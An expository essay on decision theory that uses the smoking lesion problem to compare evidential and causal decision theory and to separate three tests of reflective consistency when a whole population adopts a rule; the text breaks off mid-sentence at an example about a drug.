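# Reflective Consistency of Decision Theories When a Whole Population Adopts Them

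## The smoking lesion and the two standard rules for choosing

Decision theory is the study of how a person with given beliefs and preferences should choose. Philosophers also call a particular rule for choosing "a decision theory". Such a rule takes a person's probabilities and preferences and returns an act. Philosophers usually test a rule on one chooser at a time, by asking whether the act it favours in a given situation is sensible. They can also ask whether a person who follows the rule would go on approving of it, or whether it still gives good results once everybody follows it. A rule that passes some test of this second kind is reflectively consistent. The smoking lesion is the standard example for raising the question about a whole population.

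In the smoking lesion problem, some people have a lesion, a genetic defect in most tellings, that inclines them to smoke and also gives them cancer. Smoking itself does no harm. Smokers therefore get cancer much more often than non-smokers, but giving up cigarettes doesn't lower anyone's risk. Suppose someone knows all this and would enjoy a cigarette, but doesn't know whether they have the lesion. Should they smoke?

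The case is fictional, since smoking does cause lung cancer in the real world. The philosopher Reuben Stern calls his version Big Tobacco's Dream because it takes place in a world that the tobacco industry once hoped was the actual one. Other versions replace both smoking and cancer. A forum comment, *Other alternatives to the Smoking Lesion Problem*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory and artificial intelligence, as preferring chewing gum and throat abscesses because smoking really does cause cancer. *Egan and Agents* takes from the philosopher Huw Price the case of a chocolate lover who learns that an early stage of migraine produces both the craving for chocolate and the headache. In each version, one hidden condition leads to both the pleasant act and the illness.

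### Fisher's hypothesis

The hidden common cause began as a serious proposal. In the 1950s Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, and the *British Medical Journal* called for publicity about the danger. The statistician R. A. Fisher objected in *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957) that an association observed without an experiment always leaves two other kinds of explanation open. An incipient cancer might induce people to smoke, or smoking and cancer might both be "influenced by a common cause, in this case the individual genotype".

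He then looked for evidence in twins. Identical twins share their genes, so if genes influence smoking, their habits should match more closely than those of fraternal twins. In German data on men, Fisher (1958), in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, found distinctly different smoking habits in 24% of identical pairs and 51% of fraternal pairs. A critic replied that identical twins might copy each other. Fisher (1958), in *Cancer and Smoking*, answered with another set of identical twins, mostly women. Habits were similar in 23 of the 27 pairs separated at or soon after birth, and in 21 of the 26 pairs who grew up together. This is decent evidence, though from small numbers, that genes affect who smokes. Fisher's hypothesis also required genes to affect cancer, and the twin data didn't cover that. He only expected that groups who differed genetically would differ in their cancer rates too.

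He was wrong about the disease. *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) takes that as settled and examines only how such an able statistician made the mistake. Tobacco companies still promoted the common-cause story. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, they assumed that people who believed the story would keep smoking. The philosophical puzzle arises because one of the two standard rules for choosing appears to contradict that assumption.

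### Expected utility and the evidential rule

Both rules use expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how good the chooser considers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability.

The difficulty is deciding which probabilities to use. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam. She assigns a utility of 1 to passing without fun, −8 to failing without fun, 5 to passing with fun and −2 to failing with fun. She reasons that she is better off not having studied if she passes (5 against 1) and also if she fails (−2 against −8), so she concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is to treat the chance of passing as the same either way. Suppose it is 90% if she studies and 20% if she does not. Studying then has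 an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

The 90% and the 20% are conditional probabilities. The probability of B conditional on A, written P(B | A), is the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of A. In a population, it is the share of people with A who also have B.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) generalises the student's repair. It is the rule that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on its being performed. In the notation of Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, A stands for the act, U for the utility, and a follower of EDT picks the a that maximises

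E(U | A = a).

The rule is attractive for two reasons. First, it uses conditional probability, which has a precise definition, and not causation, which philosophers have argued about for centuries and some would keep out of an account of rational choice altogether. Second, an act's score can naturally be read as measuring how welcome the news would be that one is going to perform it, and it sounds odd to hold that a rational person should pick the less welcome of two options. Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its classical exposition in *The Logic of Decision* (1965).

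To see what EDT does with the smoking lesion, put numbers on it. Half the population has the lesion. Carriers smoke 80% of the time and everyone else 20% of the time. All carriers get cancer, which has a utility of −100, and nobody else does. Smoking is worth +10. In a population of 1,000 the groups are these:

| | Smoke | Refrain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion (all get cancer) | 400 | 100 | 500 |
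| No lesion (none get cancer) | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

These 1,000 people are the reference population, the group whose behaviour supplies the probabilities that a decision-maker uses. Of the 500 smokers, 400 have the lesion, so the chance of the lesion given smoking is 0.8. Of the 500 who refrain, 100 have it, so the chance given refraining is 0.2. A smoker with cancer ends up at −90 and a smoker without it at +10. A person who refrains ends up at −100 or 0. Hence

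E(U | smoke) = 0.8 × (−90) + 0.2 × 10 = −70

E(U | refrain) = 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20.

The smoking score is easier to remember as 10 − 80: the pleasure, less an 80% chance of losing 100. A person who takes these figures as their own probabilities and follows EDT will refrain, and by a wide margin. (*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works the same example on a scale ten times smaller and gets −7 and −2.)

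Under EDT, the margin between smoking and not smoking depends on how much more likely smokers are than non-smokers to have the lesion. Smoking adds 10 for certain, and each percentage point of that gap subtracts 1. With a gap of 60 points, smoking loses by 50. If the gap were under 10 points, a follower of EDT would smoke.

### Observing an act and intervening on it

The 0.8 and the 0.2 are the lesion rates among people who smoke and people who do not. Someone deciding whether to smoke may instead want to know what difference smoking would make to them, which these rates do not measure.

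Statisticians often encounter this and call it confounding, and Sjölander, a biostatistician, treats the smoking lesion as a textbook example. He writes the case as a series of assignments, each of which sets one variable based on its causes. Background factors determine whether a person has the lesion. The lesion and other factors determine whether they smoke. The lesion and smoking determine whether they get cancer, although the usual story gives smoking no effect at this step. Smoking and cancer determine the person's utility.

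Observing smoking means leaving all the assignments in place and selecting the people who smoke. Carriers are over-represented among them because the lesion makes smoking more likely. Intervening means removing the assignment for smoking, setting smoking to "yes", and letting the other assignments run as before. The lesion comes before smoking in the causal order, so the intervention does not affect it, and the people made to smoke have the lesion at the population rate of 50%.

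We make much the same distinction in ordinary speech. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the example of supposing that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we add this to what we already believe, we still know that none were used, so we infer that something, perhaps sabotage, must have prevented it. If we instead ask what would have happened if Germany had built them, we conclude that Hitler would probably have used them. Conditional probability corresponds to the first way of supposing, and an intervention to the second.

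Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Its follower picks the a that maximises

E(U(a)),

where U(a) is the utility a person would have if something set their act to a, whatever they would otherwise have done. In the running example the chance of the lesion stays at 50% under either act, so

E(U(smoke)) = 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40

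E(U(refrain)) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50.

| | Smoke | Refrain | Act chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | −70 | −20 | Refrain |
| CDT | −40 | −50 | Smoke |

Under CDT, smoking scores exactly 10 more than refraining whether the chance of the lesion is 50% or any other figure, because the risk of cancer lowers both scores by the same amount.

EDT gives the same answer whether or not smoking causes cancer, as long as the statistics match. Suppose there is no lesion, and smoking itself raises a person's chance of cancer from 20% to 80%. Out of 500 smokers and 500 non-smokers, 400 smokers and 100 non-smokers get cancer, just as before. Under EDT, smoking again scores −70 and not smoking scores −20. The scores under CDT are now the same, so both rules favour giving up. The student could rely on conditional probabilities for her exam because there, too, her choice affected the outcome.

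### Why the case counts against EDT

Most people think the person should smoke. *Egan and Agents* reports that philosophers have usually taken medical cases of this kind to show that CDT is the better rule. The argument behind this intuition uses dominance, the principle that if one act is better than another in every possible state of affairs, one should perform it. Smoking gives −90 rather than −100 to a person with the lesion, and 10 rather than 0 to a person without it, so it is better by 10 either way. A doctor who had seen the person's scan would advise smoking whatever the scan showed, and it seems perverse to refuse advice that one knows a better-informed friend would give.

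The student who did not want to study also reasoned from dominance, but she was wrong because studying affects whether she passes. Smoking does not affect whether anyone has a lesion. Dominance reasoning must therefore be restricted to states that are independent of the act, but followers of CDT and EDT disagree about the kind of independence required. Causal independence is enough for followers of CDT, while followers of EDT also require probabilistic independence. The lesion is not probabilistically independent of smoking.

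Robert Nozick made this conflict a central topic of the field with *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), which used a puzzle about a being who predicts people's choices. *Preface to this edition* (Cambridge University Press, 2016) describes his paper as a collision between Jeffrey's expected utility and the principle of dominance. Smoking entered the discussion soon afterwards. In May 1972, having just come across Nozick's puzzle, Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, proposed replacing the probability of an outcome conditional on the act with the probability that the outcome would follow if one were to act. His example was a man deciding whether to smoke. The man thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a genetic disposition causes both smoking and cancer, and he has no independent way of finding out whether he has the disposition.

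Stalnaker also stated the objection to EDT most memorably. If an act is evidence for a desirable state but does nothing to bring it about, he wrote, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to perform the act. Someone who refrains from smoking in the lesion world avoids a piece of bad news but gives up a pleasure without changing their chance of cancer. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, then developed the proposal into a full theory, which became the classic statement of CDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains the difference between the rules by noting that an act can be auspicious without being efficacious, and only efficacy counts in CDT.

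The objection so far concerns the advice EDT gives to one person, and it would stand even if nobody else had heard of the rule. Defenders of EDT reply by appealing to what people know about their own motives. In the running example, however, all 1,000 people face the same payoffs, and half of them smoke. Had they all taken −70 and −20 as their scores and followed EDT, all of them would have refrained, leaving no smokers from whom to calculate the 0.8. Sjölander notes in passing that, more generally, if the lesion affects neither which rule people follow nor what they believe, it can influence smoking only where some people follow neither EDT nor CDT. The figures that count against smoking come from a population that was not choosing by EDT, which leaves open what would happen to them if everyone did.

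## Three things that reflective consistency can require

People who complain that a rule undermines itself may mean that it relies on figures that stop being true once everyone follows it, that a follower would choose a different rule if offered a choice, or that a group following it ends up worse off than a group following another rule. People use words like "self-defeating" for all three, and they often mistake an argument that establishes one for an argument for another.

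### The accuracy test

The accuracy test checks whether the probabilities a rule relies on stay true once everyone in the population follows the rule. To apply it, we fix a reference population and the figures its members use, suppose that every member follows the rule with those figures, and then count again. The rule passes, with those figures, if the new counts match the old ones.

Ordinary forecasts can fail a test like this. Suppose a radio presenter reports that the motorway is jammed and the coast road is empty. The report is correct when she reads it out, but if every driver hears it and takes the coast road, it will be false within the hour. Her evidence was sound, but the report changed the behaviour of the drivers it described.

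Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our Best*, describes a similar loop in ethics. What a person can achieve often depends on what others will do, and many of them are also working out what they ought to do. Their conclusions affect their behaviour, and so everyone else's options. Act-utilitarianism is the view that each person should do whichever available act has the best consequences. Hayward objects that it treats moral choice as a reaction to the world as one finds it, although moral reasons have partly shaped that world.

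In the running example, when everyone follows EDT using the old lesion rates, everyone refrains, so the 0.8 rate for smokers no longer applies to anyone. The 0.2 rate for people who refrain becomes false, because they now include all 500 carriers and their actual rate is 0.5. Followers of CDT use only the overall share of carriers. CDT passes the test here because smoking doesn't cause the lesion, so that share stays at 50% when everyone smokes.

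The test applies to a rule together with a set of figures. EDT fails it with 0.8 and 0.2 but might pass it with others. Critics of EDT usually have this test in mind when they say that its advice in the smoking lesion would undermine itself if everyone followed it. If everyone refrained, the correlation that was the only reason to refrain would disappear. The test does not depend on how well people fare, since the 0.2 would be false even if everyone were happy with the result.

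### The self-endorsement test

A rule passes the self-endorsement test if an agent who follows it would keep it when offered a choice of rules. Only one agent needs to face the offer, and everybody else can go on as before. The agent uses its current rule to choose among the candidates, as it would for any other choice.

Writers on artificial agents take the offer fairly literally, because a program might be able to rewrite its own code or build a successor. They call a way of deciding reflectively inconsistent when it fails this test. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* distinguishes a weaker and a stricter version. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve of building another agent that decides in the same way. It is reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors that think as it does in that respect.

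His example of the gap is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50, and the agent can build either another satisficer, with an expected utility of 55, or a maximiser, which always takes the best option, with an expected utility of 90. Both are above the threshold, so the agent may build either. It is reflectively consistent, because it approves of a satisficing successor, but it is not reflectively stable. Over a long line of successors, satisficing could die out even though no agent in the line made a choice it disapproved of.

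Stability is not evidence of merit. Yudkowsky also considers an agent whose utility depends only on the number of paperclips. Its goal is stable because it expects any successor with a different goal to make fewer paperclips, so it builds only other paperclip maximisers. The same agent might still be willing to change its decision rule. For instance, if it follows CDT and expects others to predict its choices, it may expect to make more paperclips by adopting a different rule.

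The idea predates discussions of self-modifying programs. In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, Lewis (1971) asked a similar question about learning from evidence. An inductive method is a systematic way of getting from evidence to estimates, and it can be used to estimate the accuracy of inductive methods, including itself. Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals. He thought it unreasonable to adopt any other kind of method. If a method is modest, then by its own estimates some rival is more accurate, so someone who trusts the method has reason to trust the rival instead.

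Lewis tried this out on a family of methods due to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Each has a number λ, zero or greater, that sets how slowly it responds to experience. Suppose there are two possible kinds of outcome, and s of the n cases observed so far were of one kind. The estimated chance that the next case will be of that kind is

(s + λ/2) / (n + λ).

After seeing a single swan, which is white, a person using λ = 2 puts the chance that the next swan is white at 2/3. A person using λ = 0 puts it at 1, which is absurd after one swan. Under certain assumptions, Lewis found that exactly one of these methods is immodest. This seemed an ideal way to choose between them, but the immodest method is sometimes λ = 0, which he took as a reason to reconsider the assumptions, including the measure of accuracy. The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If we ignore circumstances that the evidence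 has already ruled out when estimating accuracy, every one of Carnap's methods is immodest on any evidence, so requiring immodesty excludes none of them.

Immodesty is weaker than reflective stability, because an immodest method may rate a rival as exactly equal to itself. It is stronger than reflective consistency, because it rules out cases like the satisficer above, which is reflectively consistent but believes that a maximiser would do much better. For a maximising agent, immodesty and reflective consistency are equivalent, since such an agent approves of its own kind only when no available alternative scores higher. EDT and CDT are both maximising rules, so a follower of either passes the self-endorsement test if no available rule scores higher by the follower's own calculation.

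In moral philosophy, Parfit (1984) asks in *Reasons and Persons* when a theory fails in its own terms. A person's T-given aims are the aims that, according to a theory T, he should try to achieve. T is indirectly individually self-defeating when someone who tries to achieve his T-given aims will, on the whole, achieve them less well. Parfit applies this to the self-interest theory, which gives each person the aim that his own life go as well as possible.

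One of his cases is a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He offers the only other driver, a stranger, a large reward for a lift, payable when they reach the man's home. The man never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and he can't lie convincingly. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he wouldn't pay. The stranger can tell this and drives on, and the man spends the night in the desert. He would have got the lift if he had been disposed to keep promises even when that was somewhat worse for him.

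Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, explains the word "indirectly" here. Self-defeat is direct if it results from actually doing what a theory recommends, and indirect if it results from trying to follow the theory or being disposed to do so. The man in the desert never picks a worse act over a better one, but he is in trouble because others know he never would.

The self-interest theory would require him to change his disposition if he could. In a world where nobody could deceive anybody, it might even require everyone to stop believing it. Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it requires everyone to make themselves believe some other theory. He doesn't count this as a failure, because people who comply achieve the theory's aims. He says we can't assume that the best theory must recommend belief in itself, though it is natural to hope that it would. A self-effacing theory clearly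 fails the self-endorsement test, so anyone who treats passing that test as a condition of correctness has to answer Parfit.

### The collective test

A rule passes the collective test if agents who all follow it achieve their aims at least as well as they would if they all followed another. The man in the desert was considering a change in himself alone, but in this test the whole group changes together.

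Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, each person will achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had. His standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police question two suspects separately. If both confess, each gets 10 years, and if both stay silent, each gets 2. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets 12. Confessing shortens a suspect's sentence by two years whatever the other does, from 12 to 10 or from 2 to none. Two self-interested suspects therefore both confess, and each serves 10 years instead of the 2 he would have served if both had stayed silent.

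Here, too, Parfit denies that the theory condemns itself. He distinguishes a universal theory, which applies to everyone, from a collective one, which is also meant to succeed at the level of the group. The self-interest theory is only universal, and each prisoner did what was best for himself. Parfit adds that, according to the self-interest theory, people choosing a code for schools to teach should vote against teaching that theory. So a self-interested prisoner has a reason to change how he chooses if he is deciding for both prisoners, but not if he can change only his own way of choosing.

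Parfit shows that the problem partly disappears when people share an aim. Consequentialism gives everybody the aim of making the outcome as good as possible. If a group has produced the best outcome, no member could have improved on it by acting differently, so every member has followed the theory. But a small example shows that people who all follow the theory may still not produce the best outcome.

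The example comes from Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*. Two people called Whiff and Poof each have a button. Neither can influence what the other does. The value of the resulting state of the world, which is all that either of them cares about, depends on who pushes:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

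Regan states act-utilitarianism as the view that an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good, in the circumstances, as those of any other act open to the agent. Whiff's circumstances include what Poof does. If Poof pushes, Whiff should push, because that gives 10 instead of 0. If Poof doesn't push, Whiff shouldn't either, because that gives 6 instead of 0. The same goes for Poof. So both act rightly if they both push, but also if neither does, even though the pair then gets 6 when it could have had 10.

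Regan calls act-utilitarianism indeterminate for this reason. He complains that writers almost never separate two questions: whether everyone's following a theory ensures the best outcome, and whether it is always compatible with the best outcome. For act-utilitarianism, he answers no to the first and yes to the second. Parfit reaches the same verdict with a similar example, in which consequentialism doesn't direct people away from the best outcomes but fails to direct them towards those outcomes. The collective test therefore has a strict version, on which universal adoption must guarantee that no other rule would have done better, and a lenient version, on which it must only leave that possible. The self-interest theory fails even the lenient version in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while act-utilitarianism fails only the strict one.

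The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued roughly that two sensible people would obviously both push, because players who know they are on the same side will choose the acts that lead to the best outcome. Regan agrees that both should push, but denies that act-utilitarianism makes this obvious. If Poof fails to push, for whatever reason, then by that theory it is right for Whiff to hold back, even if Whiff expected Poof to push.

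It also doesn't help to say that Whiff and Poof must act alike because they are in identical positions, which would make pushing the better choice. Regan changes the numbers so that the outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. They now get at most 3 if they act alike, and can reach 4 only by acting differently despite their identical positions.

Regan thinks the original pattern is common outside examples with buttons, and he mentions voting, paying taxes, saving resources in a shortage and keeping off the grass. Hayward makes the related point that when altruists in general each follow their individual reasons, the result is often worse than if they had followed "team-reasons", which are reasons for what the group should do. He concludes that utilitarians should accept both kinds of reasons as fundamental.

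### Regan's proof about theories that only pick acts

Regan wanted a theory that is good for one person to follow alone and also good for everyone to follow. He calls a theory adaptable if, in any situation, the agents who follow it produce the best outcome they could produce together, given the behaviour of those who don't follow it. This must hold for any number of followers, from one person to the whole population, so if everyone follows the theory, they must produce the best possible outcome.

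He then argues that no theory of the usual form is adaptable. A theory is exclusively act-oriented if whether someone follows it depends only on which act they perform, from a list such as pushing and not pushing. What they were trying to do and how they made up their mind are irrelevant. The proof uses the original payoffs:

1. Suppose that some exclusively act-oriented theory is adaptable, and that Poof does not push.
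2. Since the theory is exclusively act-oriented, it permits at least one of Whiff's two acts, and Whiff follows it simply by performing a permitted act.
3. Since the theory is adaptable, Whiff must do the best he can given Poof's behaviour if he follows it. That means not pushing, for 6 instead of 0. Not pushing is therefore his only permitted act.
4. By the same reasoning, not pushing is Poof's only permitted act when Whiff does not push.
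5. So if neither of them pushes, both are following the theory, and they get 6. But followers of an adaptable theory would have got 10, which contradicts the supposition.

The form of the theory matters in step 2, because Whiff counts as following the theory just by not pushing the button, whatever he was thinking. Regan illustrates this with a joke theory to which the proof doesn't apply. It tells each player to push if the other pushes, and otherwise to refrain from pushing while thinking of a number greater than any number the other is thinking of. Two people can't both do that, so they can't both follow the theory while neither pushes. Nobody would adopt such a theory, but it works in this case because it requires something besides the act.

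Regan shows that act-utilitarians won't necessarily do better if they have a perfect method for finding out which act is right. Whiff and Poof could both apply the method correctly, each discover that he shouldn't push because the other isn't pushing, and still get 6.

Regan's own proposal, co-operative utilitarianism, has two steps. An agent first identifies the other people who are willing and able to co-operate in producing the best consequences, and then does their part in the best plan for that group, given how outsiders behave. Regan argues that this theory is adaptable, but it demands a lot of its followers. To co-operate in his sense, Whiff and Poof must each understand the situation, know that the other understands it and has the right motives, know that the other knows this about them, and so on. Suppose each wrongly believes the other is selfish, but expects him to misjudge his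 own interests and push. Both then push and produce the outcome worth 10, but by Regan's definition they have not co-operated.

EDT and CDT each tell a person to choose the act that scores highest on a certain calculation, so both look exclusively act-oriented. Regan's proof doesn't directly apply to them, because his act-utilitarianism is objective, meaning that what is right depends on what the other person actually does and not on anyone's beliefs about it. To apply EDT and CDT, we have to add beliefs to the example. Suppose Whiff and Poof are each certain that the other won't push, and neither regards his own choice as evidence about the other's. Then EDT and CDT both tell each of them not to push, so two followers of either rule can end up with 6.

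### Each test can fail on its own

With those beliefs added, Whiff and Poof fail only the collective test. Each relies on the probability that the other will hold back, and those probabilities remain accurate when both follow the rule, because both do hold back. If Whiff alone could choose a different rule, he would keep the one he has, because any rule that got him to push would reduce the outcome from 6 to 0. They would get 10 only if both changed their rules.

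A rule can also fail the self-endorsement test alone. Parfit imagines people who can't deceive one another and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. One of them could gain by becoming a threat-fulfiller, someone who carries out his threats even when doing so is worse for him, and letting everyone know it. The others would then give him the largest share of whatever they produce together, because refusing would be worse for them. So a self-interested person in this world who can choose a new disposition will stop being someone who never does what he believes will be worse for himself.

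Yet nobody in the group needs to have a false belief. If threats are the only thing at stake, the group loses nothing by staying as it is, because a whole population of threat-fulfillers would have the same goods to divide and would sometimes destroy them.

Changing one number in the running example makes EDT fail the accuracy test alone. Suppose smoking is unpleasant, at −10 instead of +10, and people have been smoking out of habit. With the old lesion rates, EDT scores smoking at −10 − 80 = −90 and refraining at −20. Everyone who adopts EDT refrains, and the lesion rate among people who refrain rises from 0.2 to 0.5, as before. The figures are false again, but nobody is worse off for having relied on them, because the average utility is −50 when everyone refrains and would be −60 if everyone smoked. A follower of EDT who could choose another rule would also have no reason to switch, since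 no rule could recommend anything better than refraining.

With the +10 for smoking restored, universal refraining still averages −50, while universal smoking would average −40. In the original smoking lesion, a population that follows EDT with the old figures therefore fails both the accuracy test and the collective test, and the two failures are easy to mistake for one. The figures become false in the same way whether or not smoking is pleasant, so if refraining is bad advice in the original case, the false figures can't be the whole explanation.

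## The argument that advice to refrain defeats itself when everyone follows it

When everyone refrains, the correlation that gave them a reason to refrain disappears. Critics use this argument against EDT, but two of its clearest statements come from writers who use it to defend EDT. In their view, anyone who uses the smoking lesion as an objection to EDT is applying the theory to false information and then blaming the theory for the result.

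Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a woman called Eve who follows EDT to the letter. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000, with dollars standing for utility. The lesion gives cancer to 99% of the people who have it, and 1% of everyone else gets cancer anyway. The argument runs as follows:

1. Eve believes that smokers are much more likely than other people to have the lesion. Given that belief, EDT tells her to refrain.
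2. If everyone in her population follows EDT too, none of them smoke.
3. The lesion then makes no difference to who smokes, so there should be no correlation between the two.
4. Eve's belief is therefore false of the people she lives among.
5. To make it true, we would have to put her among people who choose in some other way. She would also have to be ignorant of this fact, and of her own desires.

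Eve has to be ignorant of how her neighbours decide whether to smoke. If she knew that they smoked on impulse while she decided by calculation, she would have reason to doubt that their habits were evidence about her.

Abram Demski, who also writes on decision theory for artificial agents, argues in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* that the problem is ill-posed. It assumes that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke, but people who follow EDT aren't inclined to smoke in this situation, so the carriers can't be EDT followers. In a country where everybody follows EDT, people may know that smokers abroad tend to have the lesion, but there would be no EDT followers who smoke for that pattern to apply to.

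Step 2 requires more than everyone following EDT, because EDT followers will all refrain only if they have similar beliefs and none of them likes smoking too much. With the old lesion rates from the running example, someone who values smoking at x scores it at x − 80 and refraining at −20, so they will smoke if x is above 60. Suppose the lesion gave carriers a craving worth 70, while smoking stayed at 10 for everyone else. Then all the carriers would smoke and nobody else would, even though everyone followed EDT, and smoking would correlate perfectly with the lesion. But carriers could notice such a craving and infer that they have the lesion, which is why Eve must also be ignorant of her desires. In the fuller version that Yudkowsky and Soares give, the lesion does determine whether a person likes smoking, but it only raises the value of smoking from −$1 to $1,000. With $1,000,000 at stake,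 EDT followers refrain whether or not they like smoking.

The lesion could instead influence which rule people follow, as Sjölander's framework allows. Perhaps carriers are less likely to take up EDT. Finding out that one follows EDT would then be good news, but Eve already knows that she follows it, and everyone else who follows it still makes the same choice as she does. Or the lesion could make people's hands reach for the cigarettes whatever they had decided. Carriers who follow EDT would then sometimes smoke, but no decision rule can guide movements that a person doesn't choose.

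### What each person expects and what everyone gets

In the running example, everyone values smoking at +10, so step 2 holds. Suppose all 1,000 people learn the old lesion rates and follow EDT. Each calculates an expected value of −70 for smoking and −20 for refraining, and so refrains. Half have the lesion and get −100, and the other half get 0, so the average is −50.

| | Smokers | People with cancer | Average utility |
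|---|---|---|---|
| Old habits | 500 | 500 | −45 |
| Everyone refrains | 0 | 500 | −50 |
| Everyone smokes | 1,000 | 500 | −40 |

The same 500 people get cancer in every row. The average falls from −45 to −50 because 500 former smokers each give up a pleasure worth 10 and get nothing in return.

People expected −20 but got −50 because the −20 relied on the old lesion rate among people who refrained, and 400 more carriers have now joined them. Anyone who knew that everybody was refraining could spot the mistake. If each of 1,000 people had a 20% chance of having the lesion, there would be about 200 carriers, but they all know that there are 500.

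Now suppose that one of these people must choose a single act for the whole population, and that her aim is the highest average utility. No author discussed here makes the following calculation, but it needs only the figures already given. Under EDT she compares

E(average U | everyone smokes) = 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40

E(average U | everyone refrains) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

and has everyone smoke. She has used conditional expectations throughout, as EDT requires, and got the numbers that CDT gives for a single person. They agree because she knows that exactly half the population has the lesion, so nothing she chooses can be news about how many carriers there are. A person who cares only about her own outcome doesn't know whether she is one of them, which leaves room for her choice to look like news. (If such a person had to choose for everyone, and still thought that choosing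 to smoke was a sign of the lesion, EDT would tell her to have everyone refrain.)

So EDT tells a person who cares about her own utility and uses the old lesion rates to refrain, but it tells a person who cares about average utility to have everyone smoke. The second person would smoke even when deciding only for herself, because her pleasure would raise the average by 0.01 and the number of carriers would stay at 500. The two prisoners in Parfit's example also do worse when each follows his own advice, but that is because each confession lengthens the other man's sentence. In the smoking lesion, nobody's choice affects anybody else, so if it is better on average for all 1,000 people to smoke, that can only be because smoking is better for the individuals who do it. The conflict must therefore come from the probabilities that each person applied to herself, not from a clash between private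 and common interests.

### Conditioning on an act that nobody performs

When nobody smokes, the chance of the lesion given smoking is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. The definition of conditional probability therefore doesn't imply that smoking stops being a sign of the lesion once everyone refrains, or that a follower of EDT would then feel free to smoke.

Step 3 is still technically correct. Two facts are probabilistically independent if the probability that both are true equals the product of their separate probabilities. Here the probability of having the lesion and smoking is 0, and the product is 0.5 × 0, which is also 0. But this would hold whatever the lesion did, because nobody smokes. We therefore can't infer that a smoker, if there were one, would have a 50% chance of having the lesion. Her chance could be anything from 0 to 1 without contradicting the counts, so the EDT score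 for smoking could be anything from +10 to −90. Refraining now scores −50, which is within that range.

Yudkowsky and Soares deal with this by stipulating that EDT doesn't consider acts with probability zero. This has an odd consequence, which they credit to a 1977 paper by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. If Eve's prior beliefs about what she will do are extreme enough, she can end up doing anything, whatever she knows about the world. Suppose she can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill, and she is certain that she will take the $1. Taking the $100 then has probability zero, so it drops out of the comparison and she takes the $1, as she was certain she would.

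The same goes for a whole population. If everyone is certain of refraining, everyone refrains and the average is −50, whereas if everyone is certain of smoking, everyone smokes and the average is −40. Their beliefs about their own acts are true in both cases, and EDT gives no reason to prefer one case to the other.

Sjölander notices a related "touch of circularity" in EDT, since its formula seems to determine the act from an average over people who have already performed it. He resolves this by noting that a person first chooses using a picture of the population. The real averages exist only once everyone has chosen, and they may match that picture. When the EDT followers in the running example all refrain, the real average for refraining does not match their picture, and there is no real average for smoking because nobody smoked.

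Defenders of EDT usually say that nobody is ever completely certain of her own future acts. A stray cosmic ray might hit Eve's brain and make her take the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tiny chance can make things worse. In their case, a cosmic ray very occasionally makes an agent do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and if she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If Eve believes that she almost always takes the $1, she will conclude that taking the $100 would mean a ray had struck and she would lose $900 overall. So she takes the $1. Her belief that taking the $100 goes with a hospital bill is then correct, because she takes it only when a ray has struck.

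When everyone acts on Eve's beliefs, her beliefs about smoking become false, while her beliefs about cosmic rays become true. Yet her choice is at least as foolish in the cosmic ray case, so EDT can give bad advice even when the agent's beliefs are true. The cosmic ray case also shows how much the reason for a rare act matters. If a few people in an EDT population smoked purely by accident, about half of them would have the lesion, but if they smoked because the lesion occasionally took control of a carrier, all of them would have it.

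### Whose behaviour counts as evidence

An evidentialist who still wants to refrain can reply that nobody said the whole population followed EDT. Eve's figures come from many other people who chose in different ways. Their bodies are like hers, so whatever gives them cancer will give it to her too. And if she accepted evidence only from EDT followers, she would have no evidence about smokers.

The reply is right about some of her figures. The lesion rate among smokers in the running example comes from three others by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability:

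P(lesion | smoke) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

The 0.5 is the share of people with the lesion. Eve's body is similar to theirs, which is a good reason to apply that figure to her and to think that she will get cancer if she has the lesion. But the 0.8 and 0.2 in the formula are the shares of carriers and non-carriers who smoke, and these depend on how those people came to smoke. Eve decides by calculation, and having a similar liver or similar genes doesn't mean that the lesion will influence her decision in the same way.

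Medical data have the same problem even when everybody's body works in exactly the same way. Imagine a drug that doctors give mostly to their sickest patients:

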